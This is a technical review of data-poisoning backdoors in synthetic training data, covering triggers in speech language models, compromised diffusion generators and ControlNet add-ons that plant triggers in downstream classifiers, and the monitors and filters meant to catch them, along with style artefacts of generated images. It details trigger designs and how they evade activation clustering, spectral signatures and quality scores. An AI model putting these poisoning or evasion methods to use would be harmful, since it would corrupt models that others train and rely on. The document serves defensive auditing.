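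Training the autoencoder requires poisoned recordings paired with clean counterparts. A defender who has just found a suspicious recording will rarely have a clean version of it. Xin and Lv typically use clean recordings with the same label instead, but a defender may not know the true label if the trigger has changed the model's output.

### Backdoors in speech language models

A speech language model takes a recording and a written question, such as "What is the emotion of the speaker?", and writes an answer. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues, 2025) studied one with three parts. An audio encoder turns the recording into representations, a connector converts these into a form the language model can read, and the language model writes the answer.

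The trigger was a typewriter click lasting about a fifth of a second, as loud as the speech. It made the model label a speaker's emotion as "angry" or replace the transcript with a fixed sentence. One click was enough to change the emotion label, but replacing the transcript required clicks throughout the recording because a single click could not affect distant words. When all three parts trained on poisoned data, the attack succeeded 99.2% of the time for transcription and 93.7% for emotion.

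To find out which parts could carry the backdoor, the researchers trained one part at a time on poisoned data and took the other two from a clean model:

| Part trained on poisoned data | Attack success, transcription | Attack success, emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Audio encoder | 95.9% | 90.1% |
| Connector | 59.0% | 85.3% |
| Language model | 0.0% | 57.1% |

Developers often download a ready-made encoder and train the other parts themselves. Fortier and colleagues imitated this by keeping the poisoned model's encoder and training the connector and language model on clean data. The backdoor disappeared for transcription but still worked 63.5% of the time for emotion. Checking the new training files could not have revealed the backdoor, so an auditor also needs to know where the encoder came from.

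The study then applied activation clustering to the encoder's representations. With the usual two clusters, the method failed on all four tasks tested (transcription, emotion, age and gender). The clusters mostly followed the speaker's gender, because the model had learned to recognise several features of a voice and the trigger was not the strongest. In the test with age labels, one cluster was 98% men, and only 35% of its recordings were poisoned.

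With four clusters, the poisoned recordings did end up in their own cluster for every task. But the researchers found that number by trial and error, which an auditor cannot do without knowing which recordings are poisoned. More clusters also make it harder to tell which one contains the poison. Among the recordings labelled "angry", one cluster consisted mostly of people saying "It's eleven o'clock", a harmless sentence that many actors had read for the dataset. An auditor who listened to a few recordings from each cluster would probably notice the typewriter clicks, but could easily miss a slight change of pitch.

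### Synthetic speech and music

No published audit appears to search the sound of synthetic speech or music for hidden signals before a model trains on it. The filters and detectors above were all tested on recordings of real people.

The closest example is an audit of records in Chang and Zhu (2026), *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution*, which examined 113 generated clips of Japanese speech about patient handovers, totaling about an hour and a half. Every clip had a matching transcript, note and list of facts, but the records did not show which version of the speech generator had produced it. If one version were later found to be compromised, the owners could not tell from these records which clips to remove.

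*Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025) checks synthetic speech for a different problem, training data that contains questions from the test used to evaluate the model. It looks for runs of 6 to 13 tokens (words or parts of words) that appear in both the test questions and the texts used to generate the speech. This can find a leaked question, but it can't detect a clap or a change of pitch, because neither changes the text.

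Existing filters may do worse on synthetic speech than on the recordings used to test them. The DINO filter looks for wrong labels, but the labels of synthetic speech normally match the words. If a dataset uses only a few artificial voices, its representations may also group by voice, much as the speech language model's representations grouped by gender.

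## Generators that put triggers into the images they make

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a classifier by supplying the generator that makes its training images, without touching the images themselves. Lu and colleagues built such generators for *Data-Chain Backdoor*, and classifiers trained on the output inherited the backdoor. If a generator puts the trigger in every picture it makes of a class, any pictures of that class without the trigger must come from another source.

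### From the generator to the classifier

The attacker uploads a generator to a site where people share models. It draws most classes normally but puts a trigger in every picture of a golf ball. A user downloads it, asks for pictures of each class by name, mixes them with real photographs and trains a classifier. This is clean-label poisoning, because the golf balls are labeled correctly. The attacker can later add the trigger to a picture of something else to make the classifier label it "golf ball".

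Users never type a secret word, and if they test whether the generated images improve a classifier, they will find that they do. On CIFAR-10, a classifier trained only on real images was 93.8% accurate. Adding images from an untampered generator raised accuracy to 94.53%, and adding images from the compromised generators raised it to between 94.15% and 94.39%.

Adapting Stable Diffusion 1.5 for the attack took about an hour on one graphics card. The attack does take some skill, because simply fine-tuning the generator on pictures with a fine trigger gave a success rate of only 2.5% and badly lowered its image quality.

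### Which triggers get through

A diffusion model tends to smooth away fine texture along with the noise. Many generators also work on a compressed version of the picture, which loses more detail. Coarse triggers should therefore survive better than fine ones.

Lu and colleagues tested five triggers on CIFAR-10, training each classifier on equal numbers of real and generated images. SIG is a wave of lighter and darker stripes across the whole picture. LC is another simple pattern, which they used at a quarter of its full strength. Narcissus and COMBAT are finer textures, and U-COMBAT is a version of COMBAT that uses one pattern for all images. The table compares attack success through the generator with success when the attacker adds the same share of poison directly to real images.

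| Trigger | Generator learned from a fully triggered class | Same share added directly | Generator learned from a half-triggered class | Same share added directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIG (wave) | 99.61% | 96.80% | 76.30% | 91.43% |
| LC | 72.19% | 67.27% | 14.13% | 36.18% |
| Narcissus | 63.29% | 98.79% | 58.61% | 97.88% |
| COMBAT | 75.03% | 97.72% | 63.51% | 93.28% |
| U-COMBAT | 79.80% | 97.72% | 65.22% | 93.28% |

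The wave trigger worked slightly better through the generator than when added directly, while the success of the three finer triggers fell by between 18 and 36 percentage points. When only half of the generator's training images of the class had the trigger, the wave's success fell to 76.30%. A generator trained on the class both with and without the trigger reproduces the trigger less consistently.

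The most successful trigger is not very faint. The wave's strength setting was 40, presumably in steps out of 255, compared with 10 or 16 for the finer textures. In the portrait study described earlier, most volunteers could see changes of 16 steps, though they had the original for comparison. An auditor who compares a few dozen generated pictures of one class side by side might well notice their shared stripes, but Lu and colleagues did not test this with viewers.

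The attack was weaker on larger photographs. With a generator trained from scratch and ten ImageNet classes, the wave succeeded 66.8% of the time and U-COMBAT 51.6%. With the adapted Stable Diffusion, the rates were 63.7% and 46.5%, but these rates overstate the attack's success because the test pictures carried stronger triggers than the pictures the generator had learned from. The trigger strength was 50 instead of 40 for the wave and 25 instead of 10 for U-COMBAT. The paper calls the test triggers "slightly stronger", which understates the 2.5-fold increase for U-COMBAT.

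Image quality scores did little to reveal the triggers. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how much a set of generated images differs from real ones, and lower is better. On CIFAR-10, the FID was 9.03 for the clean generator and between 8.99 and 9.47 for generators trained on a class in which every image had the trigger. For Stable Diffusion, it rose from 23.07 to 25.23 with the wave trigger.

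The Inception Score, which is higher for images that are varied and easy for a standard classifier to recognise, did rise on CIFAR-10. With the wave it went from 10.03 to 16.01, and to 13.18 when half the class had carried the trigger. Lu and colleagues describe the scores as close to those of the clean generator, which doesn't fit these two results. But a higher score normally counts as better, so the rise would give a user no reason to worry. On the ImageNet classes, the score barely changed.

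Neural Cleanse wrongly rated the finished classifiers as normal. Fine-pruning also failed. It removes the parts of a network that stay inactive on clean images, where the backdoor may be, but no amount of pruning gave both high accuracy and low attack success. Lu and colleagues did not run any filter on the training images.

### Half the class, or all of it

Adding one generated image for each real one doubles the CIFAR-10 training set to 100,000 images, with 10,000 in each of its ten classes. The trigger is in the 5,000 generated images of the target class, which make up 5% of the whole set but 50% of that class. With r generated images for every real one, r / (1 + r) of the target class carries the trigger.

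| Generated images per real image | Share of a ten-class set with the trigger | Share of the target class with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50% |
| 4 | 8% | 80% |
| 160 | 9.9% | 99.4% |
| No real images | 10% | 100% |

These mixtures are realistic. Xiang and colleagues used four generated images per real one in their main experiments. Lu and colleagues used 160 per real one in a test with only five real photographs per class. They also trained a classifier on generated images alone, using representations from a ready-made CLIP model. The attack succeeded up to 64.5% of the time in that setting.

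Spectral signatures and activation clustering require the poisoned images to be a minority of their class, which they aren't in any of these mixtures. In a fully synthetic class, every image has the trigger, so there is no separate poisoned group to find. Suppose the trigger adds 4 to one number in the representation of every golf ball image. The class average for that number also rises by 4, so when spectral signatures subtracts the average from each image, it removes the trigger's effect. The remaining differences are ordinary ones, such as the ball's size or the background, and the filter still discards the images that score highest on them.

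A generator can also add its trigger to only some of the pictures. In *TEMPO-Diffusion*, Aiken, Branco and colleagues (2026) built one that draws a small magenta square into about a tenth of the pictures of one class. The prompt contains nothing unusual, and ordinary random starting noise sometimes sets off the backdoor. They trained classifiers on 5,000 generated CIFAR-10 images per class.

With one sampler (the procedure that carries out the denoising steps), 8.8% of the images in the class had the square and the attack succeeded 96.46% of the time. With a faster sampler, which users are more likely to choose, the share of images with the square rose to 10.2% but the attack's success rate fell to 49.20%. Spectral signatures is meant to find a minority like this, 440 to 510 marked images in a class of 5,000, but Aiken and colleagues did not try it. They chose a magenta square because a program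 can count it easily, and a real attacker could use something subtler.

### Comparing with images from elsewhere

A trainer who mixed real and generated images usually knows which are which, and can compare the generated golf balls with the real ones. The two sets will differ even if the generator is clean, because every generator has its own style. So the auditor needs to check whether generated golf balls differ from real ones in a way that the other classes don't.

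Suppose that in nine classes, the average generated image differs from the average real one by 3 units in the first number of the representation, because of the generator's style. For golf balls, the gap is 3 units in the first number and 4 in the second. Subtracting the typical gap leaves 4 units that style does not explain. The attack depends on this difference between classes, since a trigger that appeared equally often in every class would not teach the classifier to favor any one label. But an attacker could make the comparison less reliable by giving each class its own trigger, and a clean generator that draws golf balls badly could produce a similar gap.

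SCR, a detector by Yang and colleagues that starts from trusted images, already compares classes in roughly this way, but its published tests did not include a compromised generator.

An auditor may be able to find a trigger that is identical in every picture even more simply, by subtracting the average real image of the class from the average generated one. In CIFAR-10, a pixel's value varies by about 60 steps from one image to the next, so the average of 5,000 images is accurate to about 0.85 steps. A wave of 40 steps or a shared texture of 10 should therefore be clearly visible in the difference, unless the generator has weakened it a great deal. Triggers that change from picture to picture would mostly cancel out.

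Without real images of the class, an auditor can give the same prompts to another generator. The two generators must have separate origins, because people often make new generators by fine-tuning an existing one, and two with a common ancestor could have inherited the same trigger.

Nobody appears to have tested either comparison as a way to catch a compromised generator. The FID scores above compare generated images with real ones, but they pool all the classes, which dilutes a change in any one of them. Al Nahian, Almalky and colleagues (2026) came closest to a comparison between generators in *Unleashing Stealthy Backdoor Pandemic by Infecting a Single Diffusion Model*. They gave 100 prompts about dogs to a clean copy of Stable Diffusion and to one they had compromised, then compared the images' CLIP representations.

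The average similarity was 0.6904 between two images from the clean generator, 0.6927 between two from the compromised one, and 0.6889 between one of each. These nearly equal figures are weak evidence about detection, because the experiment probably compared only images without triggers. The compromised generator adds its trigger only when the prompt contains certain words, and nothing indicates that the dog prompts contained them. The experiment's purpose was to show that the attack leaves normal output intact.

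### Watching the noise predictions

An auditor with access to the generator can also examine how it works while it draws. At each step, a diffusion model's network predicts the noise in the current picture, and the sampler removes part of it. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, found that the predictions at neighbouring steps normally resemble each other. When a trigger in the prompt activates a backdoor, the model has to steer towards a different picture, and the predictions jump. The measure is

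Dₜ = average of (εₜ − εₜ₋₁)² over all the numbers in the prediction

where εₜ is the noise predicted at step t and εₜ₋₁ is the prediction at the next step (the steps count down). A real prediction has thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the idea. If the prediction goes from (0.2, −0.1, 0.4) to (0.2, 0.0, 0.3), the squared differences are 0, 0.01 and 0.01, and D is about 0.007. If it goes to (0.6, −0.1, 0.1) instead, they are 0.16, 0 and 0.09, and D is about 0.083.

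The auditor first runs 500 clean prompts and records the average and standard deviation of D at each step. The check then flags a prompt if D is too far above average at any of the first 60% of steps (about 30 of 50). A fixed limit of three standard deviations would cause false alarms because each prompt is tested at so many steps. About 4% of clean prompts would exceed that limit at least once if D followed a bell curve and the steps were independent. The method therefore varies the limit, from 2.5 standard deviations at the steps where clean prompts differ most to 6 where they differ least.

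Wang and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with five backdoors. Half of the test prompts contained the trigger, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Trigger in the prompt | What the generator then draws | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invisible character | The picture with a fixed patch | 93.8% | 96.7% |
| "I like this photo." | The picture with a fixed patch | 91.2% | 95.8% |
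| "migmnekko" | One fixed picture | 96.2% | 100.0% |
| "beautiful dog" | A zebra | 74.4% | 80.4% |
| A made-up word for a dog toy | A dog toy | 74.9% | 81.3% |

The average accuracy was 86.1%, compared with 75.1% for the next best method. Detection was much worse when the backdoor swapped one object for another. An auditor who checked many ordinary prompts at 75% accuracy would be overwhelmed by false alarms. On the larger SDXL model, the average over four of the five attacks was 78.5%.

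The auditor doesn't need the model's weights, but does need a record of its noise predictions. A company that runs the generator as a service would have to provide this record, while anyone who has downloaded the generator can record the predictions directly. The clean prompts must run at the same guidance setting (how strictly the generator follows the prompt) as the suspect ones, because the setting changes the size of the predictions.

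An attacker who knows about the check can train the generator to keep neighbouring predictions similar. In the tests, this made detection worse but also severely degraded the images. If the check finds a trigger in a prompt, the generator's owner can repair the model using that one prompt. The repair took about three minutes and lowered the average success rate of four of the attacks from 84.9% to 1.5%. The repair does not affect images the generator has already made.

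Stable Diffusion 3 is a flow-based generator, so its network predicts a direction from noise towards a picture rather than the noise itself. Wang and colleagues therefore measured how much the picture changed from step to step. They could test only the two patch backdoors, and accuracy averaged 81.1%. *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026), a survey, notes that nearly all evidence of backdoors passing from generators to other models comes from diffusion models, and says it is unclear whether the findings apply to flow-based ones. Al Nahian and colleagues have one result for Stable Diffusion 3, in which their attack made a classifier mistake birds for cats 91.30% of the time, so flow-based generators are evidently not immune.

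### When every prompt is ordinary

Special words activate all five backdoors in the table, and the check compares prompts that contain those words with prompts that don't. Lu and colleagues' generators add the trigger whenever someone asks for a golf ball, so there is no clean golf-ball prompt to compare with, and any golf-ball prompts among the 500 "clean" ones would lead the auditor to treat the backdoor as normal. The generator also may not depart from its usual behavior, since it has only learned to draw golf balls with the trigger. An auditor could compare golf-ball prompts with prompts for other classes, or the generator's noise predictions with those of a clean generator, but Wang and colleagues tried neither.

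The check may also miss faint triggers, because it ignores the last 40% of the process. Wang and colleagues defend this choice with an experiment in which two backdoors confined to those late steps failed completely. They explain that late steps adjust only fine detail, which is too little to put a patch or a different object into a picture. Aiken and colleagues likewise found that their magenta square rarely appeared when they confined the backdoor to the end of the process. But a faint texture is fine detail, so late steps might be able to add one. Until someone tests this, an auditor should record all the steps.

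*Silent Branding Attack* by Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) describes generators that add a company's logo to their images without a trigger in the prompt, so a check that compares prompts would find no trigger.

Auditors have a better chance of detecting the generator in *TEMPO-Diffusion*, because the same prompt sometimes produces a marked picture and sometimes a clean one. An auditor could run one prompt many times and look for runs whose noise predictions jump. Aiken and colleagues tested a different check, ELIJAH, which tries to reconstruct the noise pattern that activates a backdoor. In its original setting, ELIJAH recovered a working pattern in none of 15 attempts on CIFAR-10, all 15 on German traffic signs and 12 of 15 on North American ones. With its best setting for CIFAR-10, it succeeded in 6 of 15 attempts.

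These counts use a lenient standard for ELIJAH, since any pattern that raised the rate of marked pictures above its ordinary level counted as a success. ELIJAH also searches one class at a time, then generates 512 pictures for inspection. For the 43 German traffic signs, one search per class would produce 22,016 pictures. Aiken and colleagues could count magenta squares automatically, but an auditor would have to look through the pictures without knowing what the mark is.

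The attack of Al Nahian and colleagues falls between these cases. It needs special words in the prompt, but users supply them unknowingly. Some are common misspellings, such as "ct" for "cat". The generator then produces an image that contains the trigger and looks like another animal, such as a dog, and the user labels it "cat". The attack succeeded 50.26% of the time when 0.5% of the prompts contained one of these words, and 94.21% of the time when 2% did.

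A person would notice the wrong label, but a program may not, because the trigger is also designed to make image-recognition models classify the picture as a cat. When the researchers used BLIP, a model that answers questions about pictures, to check whether 180 of these pictures showed the labelled object, 97.22% passed. Checking the spelling of prompts before generating images would be a better defence, but an incomplete one, because the attack also works with correctly spelled words that are typical of one class's captions.

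### Generators guided by a picture

Some generators take both a prompt and a guiding picture, such as an outline or depth map of the scene. The best-known tool for this is ControlNet, an add-on network that steers an existing diffusion model. *Losing Control* (Lapid and Dubin, 2025) showed that the add-on can carry its own backdoor. When a small logo appeared in the guiding picture, the generator ignored the prompt and produced an image of the attacker's choice.

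When 1% of the add-on's training pictures were poisoned (ten out of 1,000), the attack succeeded between 64% and 98% of the time, depending on the dataset and the version of Stable Diffusion. Poisoning 5% raised the range to between 74% and 100%. The main generator stays unchanged, so checking it alone would miss the backdoor. Hugging Face had more than 1,100 ControlNet versions at the time, and anyone could upload another.

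Lapid and Dubin report that pictures made without the logo are indistinguishable from those made with an untampered add-on. Their quality scores cover add-ons with 1%, 5% and 10% poisoning but not an untampered one, so they do not fully support this claim. Ordinary pictures do score only slightly worse as the poisoning increases. An auditor of images made this way should also ask for the guiding pictures, because they contain the trigger.

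### What a signed record can establish

Lapid and Dubin recommend verifying where guiding pictures come from, and the same advice applies to generators and their output. A signed provenance record contains details such as which version of a generator made an image, from what prompt and when. The signer's software computes a short fingerprint of the image file and these details, and signs the fingerprint with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that neither the file nor the details have changed since.

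If the maker of a well-known generator signs it and someone uploads an altered copy under the same name, the copy will fail the signature check. But a signature can't show that the generator was harmless when its maker signed it. The attacker in *Data-Chain Backdoor* could sign the compromised generator, and every golf ball it drew could carry a valid and truthful record of its origin. A supplier can also sign a false claim about which generator made the images, and the auditor learns only who made the claim.

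Good records are most useful once someone has found a problem. If one version of a generator is found to add a trigger, the dataset's owner can look up which images came from that version and remove them all, without detecting the trigger in each one. The records for the Japanese patient-handover recordings described earlier were too incomplete for this.

Records that include the random starting noise as well as the prompt would also let an auditor regenerate each image. If the result matches the file, nobody has altered the image since the generator made it, and any trigger in it must come from the generator. The auditor can then give the same prompt and noise to the clean model that the suspect generator was fine-tuned from and compare the two images. Fine-tuning changes many other things in an image, so a single pair may show little, but a difference that appears in every golf ball image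 and in no other class would be worth investigating.

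## Style artefacts in generated images and audio

Even a generator that nobody has tampered with leaves style artefacts, and unlike a backdoor, these can greatly lower a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers entirely on generated pictures and tested them on real photographs. They compared thirteen openly available generators released between 2022 and 2025 and found that the newer ones mostly produced worse training data.

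### Better pictures, worse classifiers

Each generator produced 500 pictures for each of 200 ImageNet classes, from prompts containing only the class name. The researchers trained a standard classifier on each generator's pictures and tested it on 10,000 photographs, where random guessing would be right 0.5% of the time. They also tested each classifier on new pictures from the generator that made its training data.

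| Source of training pictures | Accuracy on real photographs | Accuracy on new pictures from the same generator |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 73.0% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 (2023) | 30.5% | 51.6% |
| SDXL (2023) | 30.5% | 83.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 (2024) | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| Flux-dev (2024) | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Lumina 2.0 (2025) | 24.7% | 93.3% |
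| Qwen-Image (2025) | 9.9% | 97.9% |

The decline is less steady than the paper's wording suggests, since Stable Diffusion 3.0 did better than both 2023 models in the table. Accuracy was also lower with faster "turbo" generators, which make an image in four steps instead of 50. It fell from 30.5% with SDXL to 10.3% with its turbo version.

The classifier trained on Qwen-Image pictures had learned its training data well, but that data represented photographs poorly. An auditor who tests only on held-out generated files would see only the 97.9% score, so the test set has to contain real photographs instead.

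Training only on generated pictures is the extreme case. When Lu and colleagues added pictures from a clean generator to real ones, accuracy rose slightly, so mixing real and generated pictures can hide or offset the problem.

### Texture and fine detail

Adamkiewicz and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time from real and generated pictures to find out what was wrong with the generated ones. They trained one classifier on the altered real pictures and another on the altered generated pictures, then compared their accuracy on real pictures altered in the same way. If removing one kind of information narrows the accuracy gap, the generator was probably getting that information wrong.

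To isolate structure, they converted every picture to a depth map, which records how far away each point is and discards colour and surface texture. To isolate texture, they used BagNet, a classifier that processes patches of 9 by 9 pixels and so can't use the shape of a whole object. The generated dogs had roughly the right shape but the wrong fur, and with every generator the gap was much narrower for depth maps than for small patches.

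A similar test separates coarse from fine detail by frequency. Its filters are set relative to the Nyquist frequency, which is that of the finest wave a grid of pixels can hold, with one cycle every two pixels. A low-pass filter keeps the broad waves, up to 20% of the Nyquist frequency, and a high-pass filter keeps the fine ones, from 80% upwards. The paper's methods section attaches these limits to the wrong filters, but its results use the terms normally. The gap was wider for high frequencies.

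Part of the damage comes from the autoencoder with which most of these generators compress and expand pictures. The researchers passed real photographs through three autoencoders without generating anything, and trained classifiers on the results:

| Training photographs | Full picture | High frequencies only | Low frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 73.0% | 51.6% | 64.5% |
| Through Stable Diffusion 1.5's autoencoder | 70.5% | 37.6% | 63.1% |
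| Through SDXL's autoencoder | 69.7% | 37.1% | 62.8% |
| Through Flux's autoencoder | 70.6% | 37.7% | 63.4% |

Compression alone lowers scores by about 14 percentage points in the high-frequency test but by only two or three on full pictures. The three autoencoders also do nearly equal damage, so they can't explain why Flux-dev produces so much worse training data than Stable Diffusion 1.5.

An auditor can make a quicker check by plotting the average strength of each frequency. In natural photographs, strength S falls as frequency f rises, roughly as

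S(f) ∝ f^(−α)

If α is 1, doubling the frequency halves the strength. Earlier work cited by Adamkiewicz and colleagues found that diffusion models depart from this curve, often with too much strength at high frequencies. But over-sharpened edges add high frequencies and over-smoothed skin removes them, so a picture with both faults could have normal total strength. Training on filtered pictures takes longer but tests whether the fine detail is useful.

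### Density and coverage

Every picture in a collection can look realistic while the collection as a whole shows too few kinds of scene. Density and coverage, two measures from 2020, compare generated and real pictures by their representations. Each real picture gets a neighbourhood that reaches as far as its k-th nearest real neighbour. With M generated pictures,

density = (1 / kM) Σ (number of neighbourhoods that contain generated picture j), summed over all j

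coverage = share of real pictures whose neighbourhood contains at least one generated picture

Suppose k is 1 and there are six real pictures of dogs, placed on a line. Two on grass are at 0 and 1, two indoors are at 10 and 11, and two in snow are at 20 and 21. Each has its nearest neighbour 1 unit away, so its neighbourhood extends 1 unit in both directions. Three generators each draw six dogs:

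| Positions of the generated pictures | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 2 | 33% |
| −0.5, 1.5, 9.5, 11.5, 19.5, 21.5 | 1 | 100% |
| 5, 5, 6, 15, 15, 16 | 0 | 0% |

The generator in the top row produces only dogs on grass. All its pictures lie in two neighbourhoods, which gives a high density, but four of the six real pictures have no generated pictures near them. The generator in the middle row covers all three scenes. The one in the bottom row produces dogs unlike any in the real pictures.

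Adamkiewicz and colleagues measured density and coverage with CLIP representations of 100,000 pictures. Classifiers did better on real photographs when density was lower and coverage higher. Many of the poor generators had high density, like the top row of the example. SDXL, Sana and Stable Diffusion 2.1 were low on both, which suggests that their pictures had shifted away from real ones.

Removing suspicious files can't fix low coverage, because the problem is missing pictures. The trainer has to generate more varied pictures or add real ones. Measuring coverage also requires a set of real pictures that represents the inputs the model will receive in use.

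### What longer prompts repair

When the prompt is only a class name, newer generators tend to produce a sharp object in the centre of a plain or blurred background. Adamkiewicz and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1-nano describe each real training photograph in two or three sentences, including the background and all visible objects, and used the class name plus this description as the prompt.

Accuracy on real photographs improved, and newer generators needed the descriptions most. The results section reports that coverage rose and density fell. This is hard to reconcile with the introduction, which describes the captioned sets as dense and poorly covered, but the results section is the safer guide because it discusses the plotted measurements. Better prompts improved structure and low frequencies but hardly changed textures, such as a dog's fur, or high frequencies.

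The test shows a best case, since each caption was written from a real photograph, and a trainer who has the photographs could use them instead. Reusing captions also made the results worse. When the researchers wrote only 100 captions per class and generated five images from each, results fell most for the generators that depend on good captions. An auditor who receives the prompts with a dataset should count how many are distinct.

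### Colour

Colour is easier to check than texture because the check needs no trained model. *CoDA* (2026) found that the colours of photographs spread smoothly over a broad range, while those of generated images bunched into sharper peaks. This held for diffusion models, flow-based generators and GANs (an older type of generator). The study also paired photographs with versions redrawn by a generator, which makes a difference in subject matter a less likely explanation.

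The best-known colour artefact is the warm tint of images from OpenAI's GPT-4o. In *GPT-ImgEval*, Yan, Ye and colleagues (2025) judged by eye that yellow, orange and warm lighting dominated whenever the prompt left the colours open. Freepik ran a more controlled test, described in *Fixing OpenAI’s color bias with simple RGB scaling*, by giving GPT-4o reference images and asking for exact copies. The copies were consistently warmer than the originals, so the prompts were not the cause.

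Freepik's remedy multiplies the red, green and blue values of every pixel by fixed factors. Suppose a grey wall that should have the value 120 in all three channels comes out as 126, 120 and 105. Multiplying red by 0.95 and blue by 1.14 makes it grey again. This can correct an even tint across the picture, but not a tendency to generate too many sunsets.

Colour can also drift when a developer speeds up a generator. *DefaultShift* (2026) gave the same prompts, with details left open, to an original generator and two accelerated versions, Turbo and LCM. People sorted the images into five colour groups, and the study measured the distance between the resulting distributions. Turbo's distance from the original was 0.34 and LCM's was 0.26. Two halves of the original generator's images differed by 0.16 through chance, which leaves an excess of 0.18 for Turbo and 0.10 for LCM.

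The individual images looked plausible, and the drift appeared only across repeated samples. An auditor should therefore run the same vague prompt many times and count the colours. Splitting the reference set in half and comparing the two halves, as *DefaultShift* did, shows how much difference to expect from noise. The same method works for the other measurements here.

### How artefacts reach the next model

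An image generator learns to imitate its training pictures without separating their subjects from their flaws. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) trained a classifier to tell which of several collections a picture came from, then applied the same test to pictures from diffusion models trained on those collections. The models generated these pictures from random noise, without prompts, yet the classifier identified the source collection almost as accurately as it did for the originals. It may have recognised typical subjects as well as style, so the result shows that models reproduce some characteristics of their training collection, but not that they reproduce any particular flaw.

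*Synthetic Leprosy Image Generation Using Mask-Conditioned Latent Diffusion and Transfer Learning* (Abdulkadir, 2026) used 764 photographs of wounds in leprosy patients. Many showed a colour calibration card beside the wound. To stop the generator from learning to draw these cards, a program covered each card it found with a flat rectangle in the median colour of the surrounding pixels. This changed 313 photographs (41.0%).

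After fine-tuning on these photographs, the generator drew flat grey rectangles. It also drew paper forms and objects that looked like cards, probably because the program had missed some cards or covered them incompletely. The generator had rarely drawn any of these before, so the attempt to clean the data had replaced one artefact with another.

The evidence for the rectangles comes from looking at the pictures. An automatic detector found large flat areas in 27.8% of generated images (5 of 18) and 19.0% of real ones, but 18 images are too few to establish a difference. Abdulkadir relied instead on a second training run, in which the rectangles were visible in many outputs.

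The usual quality score, kernel inception distance, would not have revealed the filled rectangles in the generated images. It measures how much two sets of images differ, and it fell from 0.167 to 0.089 after fine-tuning, apparently a large improvement. But some of the real images used for comparison also contained filled rectangles, so drawing them may have improved the score. An auditor should check the reference set for artefacts before trusting any comparison with it.

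Flat areas are easy to find before training. Abdulkadir resized each picture to 512 by 512 pixels and flagged it if more than 20 of its 1,024 rows and columns had almost no variation in colour. This test flagged 57.8% of the largest set of wound photographs used in the generator's earlier training, because whoever prepared them had added plain bars to make them square.

Models trained on GPT-4o images probably inherit their warm tint, but there appears to be no published measurement of this. Developers do train on these images deliberately. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Echo-4o*, fine-tuned an open model called Bagel on about 180,000 of them to improve how well it follows instructions and draws imaginary scenes. A simple test would be to give Bagel the same prompts before and after fine-tuning and use a program to compare the images' average colours.

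Whether a regularity in generated data is a flaw depends on what the trainer wants the model to learn. Ye and colleagues count GPT-4o's plain backgrounds as an advantage, because a picture with only the requested objects makes the link between words and things clearer. In the experiments with ImageNet classes, plain backgrounds were part of what made generated pictures unlike photographs.

### Developers who filter generated images out

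Some developers remove generated images from their training data to avoid inheriting artefacts. *From Corpora to Co-Evolving Capabilities* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) describes how Alibaba built a collection of 440 million images for training an image generator. The pipeline uses a classifier to check images collected from natural sources and removes those identified with high confidence as AI-generated. According to the paper, hidden artefacts in such images may limit the quality the new generator can reach.

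*LPM* (2025), a report from the video company Kuaishou on a system for restoring damaged footage, gives more detailed reasons. Its developers found that many generated images have overly smooth surfaces and too little random fine detail, and they didn't want the system to learn such textures. They also score every image for texture, based partly on the share of pixels where brightness changes sharply and the share of the image's energy in high frequencies. An auditor could use a similar score to find over-smoothed pictures, though it would also be low for a genuine photograph of a clear sky.

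Neither report gives an error rate where it describes its filter, so a reader can't tell how many generated images get through.

### How well the detectors work

Published tests suggest that detectors could misclassify many images. *REALIS* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) assembled 1.43 million real and generated images, with the generated ones coming from 42 recent generators. In the hardest part of the test, real and generated images match closely in content and quality, and each has gone through one to five changes such as compression, blur or added noise. The best ready-made specialised detector had an AUC of 55.0%, where guessing would score 50%. Retraining detectors on other images from the same project raised the best result to 75.2%.

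Detectors score much higher on older benchmarks. A detector called RINE had an AUC of 97.34% on GenImage, a widely used collection from 2023, but 44.3% on the hardest part of *REALIS*. Much of the difficulty comes from image processing. One retrained detector reached 98.5% on unprocessed images in an easier part of the test. This matters for web images, which have often been compressed several times.

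A detector can also have a high AUC but a poor default threshold. On images from one version of Flux, a retrained detector had an AUC of about 92% but caught only 35% of the generated images at that threshold. An auditor should set the threshold using files similar to those being audited.

In *TextFake*, Zhang, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images full of text, such as screenshots and documents. A representative group of detectors averaged 51.8% accuracy, down from 86.7% on GenImage, and the best method tested reached 79.3%. Most errors were missed fakes. The many sharp edges of letters seem to mask the fine traces that detectors rely on. In *REALIS*, by contrast, processing often made detectors flag real images as generated, so an auditor can't assume that detectors will always err in the same direction.

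One detector in *TextFake*, DFFreq, caught 32.5% of the generated images and wrongly flagged 0.4% of the real ones. If a developer ran it on a million screenshots, 100,000 of them generated, it would remove 32,500 generated images and 3,600 real ones at those rates. The remaining 67,500 generated images would make up 7% of the set, down from 10%.

Detection accuracy for GPT-4o images depends heavily on the detector. Yan and colleagues tested seven detectors and found accuracies from 73.81% to 99.60%. Only one exceeded 95% in their table, although they conclude that most did. For a detector called NPR, the table gives 78.25% and the text gives 99%. They use the higher figure to argue that GPT-4o enlarges its images internally and leaves traces of this, so that argument needs checking.

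### When the data is meant to be generated

Someone who has deliberately bought or made generated data needs to know which artefacts the files contain and whether those artefacts will harm the model. A classifier that detects generated files doesn't help with this, because all the files are generated. Measuring coverage, counting colours and training on filtered pictures are more direct ways to find out.

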